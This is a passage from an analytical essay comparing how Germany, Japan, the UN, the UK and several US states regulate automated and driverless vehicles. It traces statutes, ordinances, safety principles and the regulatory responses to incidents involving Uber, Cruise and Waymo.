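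These clauses began as soft law. The transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reported in June 2017, and the bill cites its seventh recommendation as the source for putting life first. The government did not write rules for particular dilemmas because, according to the bill, any list of cases would be incomplete, whereas an abstract rule can set limits for whoever programs the vehicle.

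A ban of this kind is easier to check than a "sufficient distance", but an inspector still has to examine how the software makes its decisions. The German traffic code requires drivers to take special care around children and older people, for example by slowing down, so a law-abiding vehicle has to recognise them. The software must use this information in ordinary driving but disregard it in an unavoidable collision.

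The clause also leaves open whether a vehicle may steer towards one person to spare two, since the number of people is not a personal characteristic. The duty to reduce damage could be read as allowing it, but the bill bases the rule on the constitutional guarantee of human dignity, which the Federal Constitutional Court relied on in 2006 when it barred the state from shooting down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. Engineers have to decide the question, even if only by programming the vehicle to brake and stay in its lane.

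### German ordinances and the text of 2026

The act listed the abilities vehicles must have and left the tests for them to an ordinance, which the transport ministry could issue only with the Bundesrat's consent. According to the bill, authorities could not yet verify everything on the list, and for a transitional period it accepts the manufacturer's own declaration where no test was available. The ordinance came into force on 1 July 2022, less than a year after the act, although the theory of ossification predicts a long delay at this stage. It covers operating permits, the approval of operating areas, registration, market surveillance, and the duties of manufacturers, keepers and supervisors. An annex contains the technical requirements, according to Future Transport-News' *German government announces new regulations for autonomous vehicles*.

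Early use was modest, as the government had expected. Its bill assumed that private citizens would not own such vehicles in the foreseeable future, and estimated that compliance would cost commercial keepers about €10.5 million a year. The first approval, in November 2022, went to a Bosch and Mercedes-Benz system for cars that park themselves at low speed in a garage at Stuttgart airport. The system meets the legal definition of Level 4 driving, but it is very different from the shuttle buses and delivery vehicles that the bill describes. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) also grants EU approvals for Level 4 vehicles, but only for small production series, according to its *Automated / Fully Automated Driving*.

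Legislators have since amended the sections, but not the rules of conduct. The text as amended to 12 May 2026 differs from the official text of November 2023 in two relevant ways. Section 1a now refers to "automated" functions instead of "highly or fully automated" ones. More importantly, section 1e(1) now accepts an EU approval for driverless vehicles, or a comparable approval under rules that apply in Germany, in place of a German operating permit. The ten abilities in section 1e(2) are still those that the Bundestag passed in May 2021. This is weak evidence on whether the Collingridge dilemma applies strongly here. If it did, experience should have exposed mistakes in the early rules by now, but so few vehicles are in service that there has been little experience to learn from.

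Remote driving needed a separate ordinance because the 2021 act had deliberately left it out. The ministry signed the ordinance on 16 July 2025, and it took effect on 1 December 2025. A person in a control centre drives the vehicle over a wireless link, watching through cameras and sensors, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*. A human still makes the driving decisions, so the ordinance adds little to the law on how machines behave. But it authorises trials for only five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, which is the sort of built-in correction that Collingridge recommended.

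### Japan, conditions of use and then a permit

Japan passed its Level 3 law two years after Germany but approved a car a year before Germany did. The 2019 amendments defined "automated driving equipment" in both the Road Transport Vehicle Act, which governs vehicles, and the Road Traffic Act, which governs how people use the roads. They also provided for safety standards for the equipment, according to City-Yuwa's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Japan's standards applied from April 2020 and, according to the German evaluation report, were largely identical to the criteria the UN adopted that June. Honda received approval for a car with a traffic-jam system in November 2020 and released about a hundred in March 2021, for lease only.

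The comparison is relevant to Jasanoff's prediction that services open where permission comes first. Germany gave permission first, in 2017, but no cars followed. Honda's car appeared in Japan, which was first to have both permission and a technical standard that a manufacturer could meet.

The Japanese rules for drivers are also more concrete than the German right to "turn away" from the traffic. According to slides from SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme on automated driving, a driver need not watch the road while the equipment is working within its conditions, and may talk on a hand-held phone or keep looking at a screen, both of which the Road Traffic Act normally prohibits. Each system has its own conditions, typically slow motorway traffic and no heavy rain, snow or fog. When they no longer hold, the equipment signals the driver to take over.

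Until 2022, driverless vehicles could use public roads in Japan only for tests, with special permission from the police, who in September 2019 had published guidelines on obtaining it. The amendment of April 2022 replaced this with a regular permit and created a legal category, "specified automated operation", for driving without a driver. The definition requires equipment that can stop the vehicle immediately, automatically and safely, whereas Germany lists the safe stop as one of ten requirements. The National Police Agency published draft detailed rules for comment on 27 October 2022, as the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu reported, and the scheme took effect on 1 April 2023.

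A company that wants to run a service submits an operating plan to the public safety commission of the prefecture, which oversees the local police. Jiji Press' *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023), whose headline notes that the scheme excludes private cars, lists the permit holder's main duties. The company must

- appoint a chief supervisor for the operation,
- install remote monitoring equipment that shows video, sound and the vehicle's position, and
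- protect the system against cyberattacks.

These are duties on an organisation, and most of them do not need the translation that made "sufficient distance" so awkward. For example, an official can visit a control room and see whether the screens show the inside and outside of the vehicle. The duties are closer to a maker's duty than to a rule of conduct, in the terms used at the start. Japan thus opened its roads to driverless services with rather few new rules on how the vehicle should drive, and relied on approval of the vehicle and a responsible person watching it.

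The first service under the law was small. In Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, seven-seat electric carts run on a path reserved for pedestrians and cyclists, and one supervisor watches three of them. They had been running there at Level 3 since 2021. According to Japan's economy ministry (METI, 2023), the transport authorities approved the vehicle for Level 4 on 30 March 2023, the permit followed on 11 May, and the Level 4 service started on 21 May. Seven weeks from the law's entry into force to the first paying service is fast, but the ministries had been preparing this project since 2021 and had timed its tests around the new permit. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary company could use the law. The government's target was at least 40 Level 4 sites by around fiscal year 2025.

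### The UN's rules for driverless vehicles

The national laws for Level 4 were meant to be provisional. The German bill describes its rules as an interim measure until European harmonisation, to be adapted once there are sufficient EU requirements. The UN is now close to supplying a common technical standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft in January 2026 after two years of drafting. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the draft on 24 June.

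As of December 2026, the rules are not yet in force. The vote produced a draft UN Regulation No. 185, which the treaty office of the United Nations (2026) sent to the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July. The parties have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do so, which means at least twelve of the 57, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of January 2027. Regulation 157 went through the same six-month wait in 2020, so a rejection at this stage would be a surprise.

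The new regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the manufacturer presents to the approval authority, rather than a table of following distances like the one in Regulation 157. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and must have a safety management system. This makes it possible to regulate city driving, for which nobody could write a complete table of numbers. However, two authorities could disagree about the same evidence, which is harder when the rule is a fixed distance such as 26.7 metres.

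Much of the work was amending older rules that assume a driver. By June 2026, expert groups had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 existing UN regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the new regulations the start of an evolving framework and expects further refinement as the systems mature. Germany may not need another statute to accept approvals under Regulation 185, because section 1e(1) already accepts comparable approvals under any rule that applies there. A driverless vehicle would still need an approved operating area and a technical supervisor who can switch it off.

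## The United Kingdom: a framework statute with the details left for later

Britain has had a separate statute on self-driving vehicles since May 2024, whereas Germany and Japan added sections to existing acts. As of December 2026, no manufacturer can use the statute's central procedure. Parliament left most of the working detail to regulations, and ministers have yet to make many of them.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
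| --- | --- |
| Insurance for crashes while a car drives itself (2018 act) | In force since April 2021, for listed vehicles only |
| Permits for driverless passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on words such as "self-driving" in marketing | Apply from 7 January 2027 |
| Statement of safety principles | Draft; due before Parliament in 2027 |
| Authorisation of vehicles, licensing of operators, enforcement | Planned for the second half of 2027 |

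### A testing code, an insurance act and an empty list

In July 2015, Britain's Department for Transport published a code of practice for testing driverless cars on public roads. Officials had concluded that existing law allowed such tests if a test driver was present and took responsibility for the vehicle, so Britain needed no new rule to permit them. The code was soft law, and developers still run trials under a later version.

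The first statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, dealt with who pays after a crash. After an ordinary crash, the careless driver's insurer compensates the victim. Without the Act, if software was driving, the victim might have to sue a manufacturer and prove a defect. Under the Act, the vehicle's insurer pays first, even if the injured person was sitting in the driver's seat, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A policy may exclude injuries to policyholders who tampered with the software or neglected a safety-critical update.

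These rules cover only vehicles that the Secretary of State for Transport has put on an official list of those able to drive themselves safely. The government had listed none by the time Parliament passed the 2024 act. The Department for Transport says the new authorisation procedure will replace the list when it takes effect. The list looks like an example of the misdirected early law that Collingridge's dilemma implies, although the insurance principle has survived.

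### The Law Commissions' review

The government gave the larger questions to the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms. They published their first consultation paper on 8 November 2018. In 2019 the Scottish Law Commission expected the final report in 2021, but the report came out on 26 January 2022. By then the Commissions had consulted three times and received 404 written responses, according to TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers*.

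The Law Commissions' main recommendation was a new act that would draw a sharp line between features that assist a driver and features that drive. The Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022) gives adaptive cruise control as an example of assistance. Once an authority had accepted a feature as self-driving, the person in the driving seat would no longer be legally responsible for how the car drove. Solicitors Journal's *Report proposes 'users-in-charge' of self-driving cars should not be liable* (2022) explains that the company that had obtained the authorisation would face sanctions instead.

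The Commissions also noticed the problem engineers had when they tried to formalise "sufficient distance". In 2019 the Law Commission proposed a forum where developers and regulators could work out what vague terms in legislation and the Highway Code meant for software.

The government introduced its bill in November 2023, and it received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Parliament took about six months to pass it, after more than three years of review and almost two years of preparation inside government. Measuring only from the bill's introduction would therefore leave out most of the time it took to make the law.

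### Who answers for the driving

A vehicle will need both type approval and a separate authorisation before it may drive itself in Britain. Type approval covers its technical requirements. Authorisation depends on the "self-driving test" in section 1 of the act, which requires that a feature of the vehicle be intended to let it travel autonomously and be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if nobody is controlling it and nobody is watching it or the road in order to intervene at once.

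Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company or person responsible for how it drives. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that this entity must be of good repute, be competent, and have enough money to update the software and pay penalties. Its responsibility lasts for the life of the vehicle. If a vehicle breaks a traffic rule or stops meeting the self-driving test, the authorities will be able to impose fines, require changes or withdraw the authorisation.

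Some vehicles require a person who can take over from the system. While the system drives, this person is the "user-in-charge" and must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. Users-in-charge are immune from offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, but they remain responsible for such things as unpaid tolls. They may look at the car's built-in screen but may not use a mobile phone, although Japan allows phone use.

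The immunity ends when the time allowed for responding to a "transition demand", the system's request that the person take over, runs out. UN Regulation 157 sets that time at a minimum of ten seconds. The British act contains no figure, and in December 2025 the department asked the public whether there should be one. The newer UN rules for driverless systems leave manufacturers to justify their own figure, so British officials have two different international models.

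Vehicles that need no such person will have a licensed operator who oversees the journey and deals with breakdowns and other problems. One company may be both the operator and the authorised entity. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame, as their counterparts do for aircraft and trains.

### How careful is a careful driver?

Section 2 of the act requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

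The phrase is close to one that British courts already use for careless driving, which a person commits by driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Magistrates apply that standard afterwards to one person's driving on one occasion, whereas the 2024 act requires an official to apply much the same words beforehand to software that may drive thousands of cars.

The Law Commissions had put forward two alternatives: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a system safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39% opposed it.

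In June 2026 the current government published a draft statement in a consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Although the act allows a higher standard, the draft adopts the minimum. Officials argue that nobody has defined what a better than careful and competent driver would do, that the UN rules use the same benchmark, and that a stricter one could delay vehicles that would save lives. The answers the department received support the first argument. When it asked what distinguished the higher standard, many described behaviour that others had listed under the lower one.

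The standard is still higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted. Participants in six public workshops accepted the standard more readily once they understood this.

Officials also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and rejected it, mainly for lack of data. A rough calculation supports them. About five people die for every billion miles driven on British roads. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below the human one, the fleet would need

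n > 3 / (5 per billion miles) = 600 million miles

without a single death. The department cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. That is less than a tenth of the distance, and on other roads. Injuries and minor collisions are more frequent, so a target for those would need fewer miles, but pilots in a few British cities would still struggle to supply them.

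### Ten principles without a number

The draft therefore describes behaviour.

| | The vehicle should | Explanation in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | obey traffic law and the Highway Code | including signs, speed limits and temporary restrictions at roadworks |
| 2 | stay under control | smooth and stable driving, even when something unexpected happens |
| 3 | anticipate, detect and respond to hazards | timely action that suits the situation |
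| 4 | adapt to road and weather | safe margins |
| 5 | be predictable | clear signals that other people understand |
| 6 | improve road safety for all | no disproportionate rise in risk for any group |
| 7 | interact safely with other road users | consideration for those most at risk, such as cyclists and children |
| 8 | interact safely with emergency services | detecting and responding to their instructions |
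| 9 | drive itself only within its design limits | recognising the limits and having a plan if it may exceed them |
| 10 | suit the territory where it operates | comparisons only with representative British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding |

The first principle uses the same technique as the clauses in Regulation 157 and the German act that bring in the whole traffic code by reference. It goes a little further, because much of the Highway Code is advice, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence for a human driver. Under the principle, an official must consider that advice before authorising a machine. It is still unclear what the advice, including the rule on mirrors, means for software.

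Principles 2 to 5 and 7 restate what a driving examiner looks for. "Safe margins" is no more precise than Germany's "sufficient distance", so a test engineer would still have to choose a number. The agencies have to supply that detail. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency have turned the examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, which they intend to use first for pilot services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach to lane keeping systems, with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners as the benchmark. Both methods base the standard on a driver whom an official could observe rather than an abstract one.

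The government had promised the sixth principle, on equality and fairness, before the draft appeared. PACTS (2024), a British road safety body, pointed to that promise in the notes published alongside the bill. The principle is meant to rule out a fleet that reduces deaths overall by protecting its passengers well while hitting more cyclists. However, it does not define how large a difference counts as "disproportionate", and checking it would take separate injury figures for each group, which are even scarcer than the totals. For unavoidable collisions, the draft's only guidance is that the vehicle should minimise potential harm. It does not include Germany's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics.

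Officials left out some matters, such as cybersecurity and seat belts, because they think other parts of the scheme suit them better. For seat belts, that is the operator's licence, which will cover problems during a journey. In a summary of replies to an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), 61% of those who answered agreed with the proposed exclusions. Most of those who objected wanted a principle on cybersecurity or on explainability, the ability to find out why a vehicle acted as it did. Others complained that the approach relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers.

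Whether the ten principles will be rules of conduct is debatable. The act requires the Secretary of State to have "particular regard" to them, which seems to leave room to authorise a vehicle that does poorly on one. The self-driving test contains a firmer rule, backed by the threat of sanctions, that the vehicle must travel legally. Britain's binding rule for machines will therefore be mostly the law for human drivers, with the principles as guidance on the rest.

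The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft on behalf of the transport technology industry. There was no sign of a government response by early December. The roads minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final statement would come before it in 2027. The statement needs Parliament's approval to take effect.

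### Passenger permits and protected words

Ministers brought the permit scheme into force first. Taxi and bus laws are written for vehicles with licensed drivers, and a permit under Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* can set those laws aside for a particular service. Each permit must specify the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. A permit can last up to five years, but the first pilots will get about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. If a service resembles a taxi, each local licensing authority in its area must consent.

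Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by that date, and the service launched without a permit under the older private hire rules. A licensed driver sits ready to intervene and remains legally responsible. This partly supports Dickinson's view that general law can accommodate new machines, although the service fits the older rules only because it keeps the driver the machine was supposed to replace.

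The need for local consent may slow the next step. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent but has given no date. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will hold in London.

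From 7 January 2027, companies may not use "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" or similar terms to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that a feature name such as "autonomous emergency braking" remains lawful if it does not suggest that the car drives itself. If the list is still empty in January, no company can advertise any car in Britain as self-driving.

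### What the years after enactment went on

The government started an implementation programme in 2024 that involves seven ministries and agencies. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, they have to draft regulations and prepare to authorise vehicles, monitor them and investigate incidents. The first calls for evidence on the act came in June 2025, almost thirteen months after Royal Assent. A general election changed the government six weeks after Royal Assent and may have contributed to the delay, but the department does not give a reason in its own account.

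Officials then consulted on one subject after another. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), in *Regulating the future*, count the call for evidence of December 2025 as the fourth since that summer. It contained 125 questions, according to the law firm SHMA's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026). Some concerned basic points that Parliament had not settled when it enacted the procedure, such as what evidence an application should contain and when a software update should require a new authorisation.

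The permit regulations took almost a year to go from options assessment to entry into force, and more than half of that time came after the public consultation closed. The department submitted its assessment of the options on 19 May 2025, and the Regulatory Policy Committee cleared it on 26 June (*Automated Passenger Services (APS) permitting*, 2025). The consultation ran from 21 July to 28 September and drew 169 responses. Almost seven months later, on 23 April 2026, the government laid the regulations before Parliament with a single change, wider data sharing with emergency responders (Lightwood, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026). They took effect on 15 May.

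McGarity's theory of ossification correctly predicts a long delay between statute and regulations, and the UK's delay was longer than the year Germany needed. But his explanation for the delay fits less well, since the outside review of the permit scheme took under six weeks. Consulting the public and processing the replies took much of the time.

Some of the remaining delay probably came from waiting for the United Nations. The department intends to base its type approval requirements for automated vehicles closely on the UN's draft Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. British rules written in 2024 might have needed rewriting, so waiting had some value, as Rinehart's argument suggests.

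The target for the whole framework, the second half of 2027, now looks hard to meet. According to GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework*, the government promised in late 2025 to hold another consultation, on the drafted rules, in the second half of 2026. There was no sign of it by early December. The permit rules came into force about ten months after their consultation opened. The marketing rules took nineteen months, including six months' notice for companies. If the consultation on the framework opens in January 2027, its rules would come into force in November 2027 at the pace of the permit rules, or in August 2028 at the pace of the marketing rules.

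## The United States: early state laws and no federal statute

A US state passed the first statute on self-driving cars, and fifteen years later the country still has no national one. In Britain, one act of Parliament could cover the whole subject, but American law divides it between the federal and state governments. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, while the states license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic rules. A self-driving car falls under both because its driving system is both the driver and part of the vehicle's equipment.

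### Nevada legislates before there is a product

Nevada's bill became law in eighty days. Legislators introduced it on 28 March 2011, the Assembly passed it 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1, and the governor signed it on 16 June, according to the Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011). Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, did not start a paid robotaxi service until December 2018. If legal lag is measured from first commercial use, Nevada's is negative by more than seven years.

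The Nevada Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) record Google's case for a bill on autonomous cars at a hearing in April. Its representative, David Goldwater, asked members to imagine a state that could "get the law in front of this kind of technology", and presented the bill as economic development that would cost the state nothing. One member asked whether companies would commit to developing the cars in Nevada rather than in California or Arizona. Goldwater replied that such commitments were hard to make, but that businesses would move to states with forward-looking laws. When another member asked whether the cars were five years away, he gave no date.

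Nevada's statute contained hardly any rules. It required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write them, including minimum safety standards, insurance requirements and limits on where companies could test (Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 482A.100*, 2013). The department's first rules took effect on 1 March 2012, eight and a half months after the governor signed the statute. Britain's 2024 statute also delegated the rules, and writing them took far longer, but Nevada's officials had only test cars to regulate.

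### Smith's finding that the cars were probably legal already

Calo (2011), in the blog post *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, remarked that he knew of no law against driverless cars. Bryant Walker Smith, who later drafted the model state law, checked this in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal*. He started from the principle that everything is permitted unless something prohibits it, reviewed the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, NHTSA's regulations and the vehicle codes of all fifty states, and found no general prohibition.

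The hardest legal obstacle was the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Because a treaty ranks as federal law in the United States, no state can override it. Smith (2013), in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, argued that a car that drives as safely and lawfully as a person would is under control, whether its legal driver is a human, a computer or a company. Germany's government faced almost the same sentence in the Vienna Convention and created a technical supervisor who can switch the car off, a role Smith's reading did not require. No court had endorsed his reading, and he found a few state rules that did cause trouble, such as New York's requirement that a driver keep one hand on the steering wheel.

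If Smith was right, Nevada, Florida and California, the first states to legislate, had added requirements for cars that were already legal. Nevada required special registration for both the car and its operator, while neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither.

Smith thought the early statutes reduced uncertainty a little, since "definitely legal" is worth more to a company than "probably legal", and that they set basic safety requirements and started a public discussion. The Nevada hearing suggests a commercial motive as well, since Goldwater's main offer to the state was new business. A statute passed to attract business is a poor measure of how fast a legislature responds to a technology, so forecasters should be cautious about counting Nevada as evidence that law can be quick.

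Nevada's rules did not last, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts for law written before anyone knows what matters. A 2017 Nevada statute allowed cars with no driver at all if they could detect a failure in their own system and then stop safely (Stinnesbeck, 2017, *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles*). The department repealed one of its original rules in March 2019 (Nevada Administrative Code, *Section 482A.150*). It also no longer has to write regulations. Under the current text of the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Section 482A.100*, it "may" adopt them, but they must not impose additional requirements. Experience led Nevada to remove rules rather than improve them. Smith told a reporter that special regimes of this kind were "probably looking at the wrong things", according to Stanford CIS's article *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*.

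### California, Arizona and Texas

By November 2017, 21 states and Washington, D.C. had passed legislation on autonomous vehicles, by Stinnesbeck's count, and governors in five states had issued executive orders. Many of these measures only commissioned a study. The three states where most autonomous driving now happens regulated it in quite different ways.

| | California | Arizona | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
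| First measure | 2012: statute | 2015: governor's order | 2017: statute |
| Rules expressly allow cars with nobody inside | April 2018 | March 2018 | September 2017 |
| Car must be able to obey traffic law | April 2018 | March 2018 | September 2017 |
| Company answers to police for a traffic violation | July 2026, by notice without a set penalty | March 2018, by citation | September 2017, as the car's legal operator |
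| State permit | since 2014 | none; a written statement is enough | since 2026, under a 2025 statute |

California regulated autonomous vehicles in stages, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A 2012 statute allowed tests with a driver. Regulations for those tests followed about two years later, in 2014, and regulations for driverless testing and commercial use took effect about four years after that, on 2 April 2018. At each stage, companies needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

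In 2015, Arizona's governor issued an order that set up an oversight committee and directed state agencies to support testing. A second order, issued on 1 March 2018, expressly covered vehicles with no person in them. Waymo had already been running cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat since at least late 2017. Under the second order, a company had to state in writing that its car could obey traffic law and would come to a safe stop if its system failed, and police could cite the company if the car broke the rules. The legislature put much of this into a statute in 2021.

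The Texas statute of 2017 required no permit for driverless cars. A car had to be capable of obeying traffic law, carry a recording device and be insured. The owner of the driving system counted as the operator for traffic offences, and cities could not add their own rules. In 2025 the legislature required companies to obtain state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods without a driver, and let officials suspend it. The requirement did not apply until 2026, so ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) still called it new that June. By then, a Waymo car had tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another had driven into flood water.

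This record fits poorly with Jasanoff's prediction that services open where permission comes first. Nevada gave permission a year before any other state, yet the companies went elsewhere. Of the crashes that autonomous vehicle companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021, 1,352 happened in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas, and fewer than 100 in any other state. Those three states had very different laws. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, suggests that some companies choose California for its certainty and others Texas for its flexibility, and notes that Waymo has done both. Californian engineers may also have preferred to test near home.

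### Where the rules of conduct begin

In all three states, the general duty to obey traffic law came on the same day as explicit permission to drive with nobody inside. Bennett Moses's classification, combined with Dickinson's point about organised interests, suggested that permission would come well before rules of conduct. That was wrong for the one-sentence rule that incorporates the traffic code by reference, probably because such a rule is so easy for a legislator to add. California's version shows how little the rule can require. To deploy its cars, a manufacturer had to certify that they were capable of complying with the rules of the road, and the state accepted the certification without verifying it.

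Rules written specifically for machines came eight years later in California. In 2024 the legislature passed AB 1777 after San Francisco's public safety officials complained that robotaxis were getting in their way. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the DMV regulations of 28 April 2026 that carry out the law. An emergency official can now send a manufacturer an electronic message that closes an area to its cars. The manufacturer must direct any cars inside to leave within two minutes, and no others may enter. This rule of conduct has no counterpart for human drivers, whom police officers wave away one at a time. Because the rule was new, nobody had to make a vague phrase such as "sufficient distance" precise first.

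Other provisions require companies to report certain behaviour without forbidding it. A company testing autonomous cars must report each time one brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Sudden braking can cause rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California between 2018 and 2022. If the data suggest a sensible limit on braking, regulators will already have a definition of hard braking to use.

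### A traffic ticket without a fine

The provision that drew the most attention lets police act against a car with no driver to ticket. An earlier version of AB 1777 would have made the manufacturer liable for every violation and sent the cases to traffic court. The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, objected in August 2024 that this was "not operationally viable" (*Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024*, 2024).

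Under the enacted version, an officer who sees a violation places a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" in the car with its registration papers, and no court is involved. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. Under the California Vehicle Code's *VEH § 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The section had no effect until the DMV issued regulations, so police could not start issuing notices until 1 July 2026 (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026), almost two years after the legislature acted.

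No law sets a penalty. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that a human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and loses their licence, while nobody knows what the DMV will do about a notice. Police do not have to send the department a copy, so it depends on companies to report their own offences. Arizona's 2018 order was blunter and faster. The two states have had similar written rules of conduct since spring 2018, but they differ in who can enforce them and how.

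The regulations took twenty months from first draft to adoption. The DMV published a draft in August 2024, opened the formal procedure in April 2025, and revised the text after public comment in December 2025 and again in February 2026. McGarity's account of ossification fits fairly well, including its point about lawsuits. The same package allowed driverless heavy trucks for the first time, and in August 2026 the Teamsters union (2026) sued to have the truck-testing rules repealed, arguing that the department's procedure was flawed. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports wariness and litigation more widely as driverless trucks move from testing into use.

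### What happened after the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a test operator behind the wheel. The crash should have led to new law if legislatures act out of fear, as Dickinson's cycle predicts, or once they learn something, as Rinehart's argument implies.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the fatal crash, but he left his order of 1 March in place, and three years later the legislature confirmed the permissive approach. California's driverless regulations took effect two weeks after the crash, but the DMV had finished them before it happened, and they loosened the rules. Texas did not tighten its law until 2025. Prosecutors charged the test operator over the death and not the company, so ordinary criminal law treated the car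 as one with a human driver.

The response may have been weak partly because the public attributed the crash to a careless operator, who had been watching a video, rather than to a dangerous kind of machine. Hardly anyone outside a few suburbs had encountered such a car at the time, which may also have contributed.

### Cruise, and the gap between a warning and a ban

The 2023 failures of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, changed the law. That August, days after a state commission let Cruise charge for rides around the clock, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. Under the 2018 regulations, the only penalties the DMV could impose were suspending or revoking a permit. It instead negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily halved its fleet.

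On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators video of the first collision without showing or mentioning the dragging. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, General Motors eventually stopped funding the service, and Cruise paid a criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report.

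Condemning any of this would have required no new rule of conduct, since a company must not mislead its regulator, whatever it makes. But officials lacked a response between a warning and a ban. Under the 2026 regulations, the DMV may now restrict a company's fleet size, hours, area, type of road or weather conditions. The committee staff noted that these tools mirror the voluntary cut of 2023. The regulations came a little over two and a half years after the dragging.

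### Waymo and the freeways

Driverless cars kept causing trouble at emergency scenes while the DMV was drafting its rules. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, many of them at dead traffic lights. Dispatchers rang the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Smith points out that a federal advisory committee had warned about this kind of failure a year earlier. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. The power cut strengthened the case for that rule but was not its origin, because the 2024 statute had already required a dedicated line.

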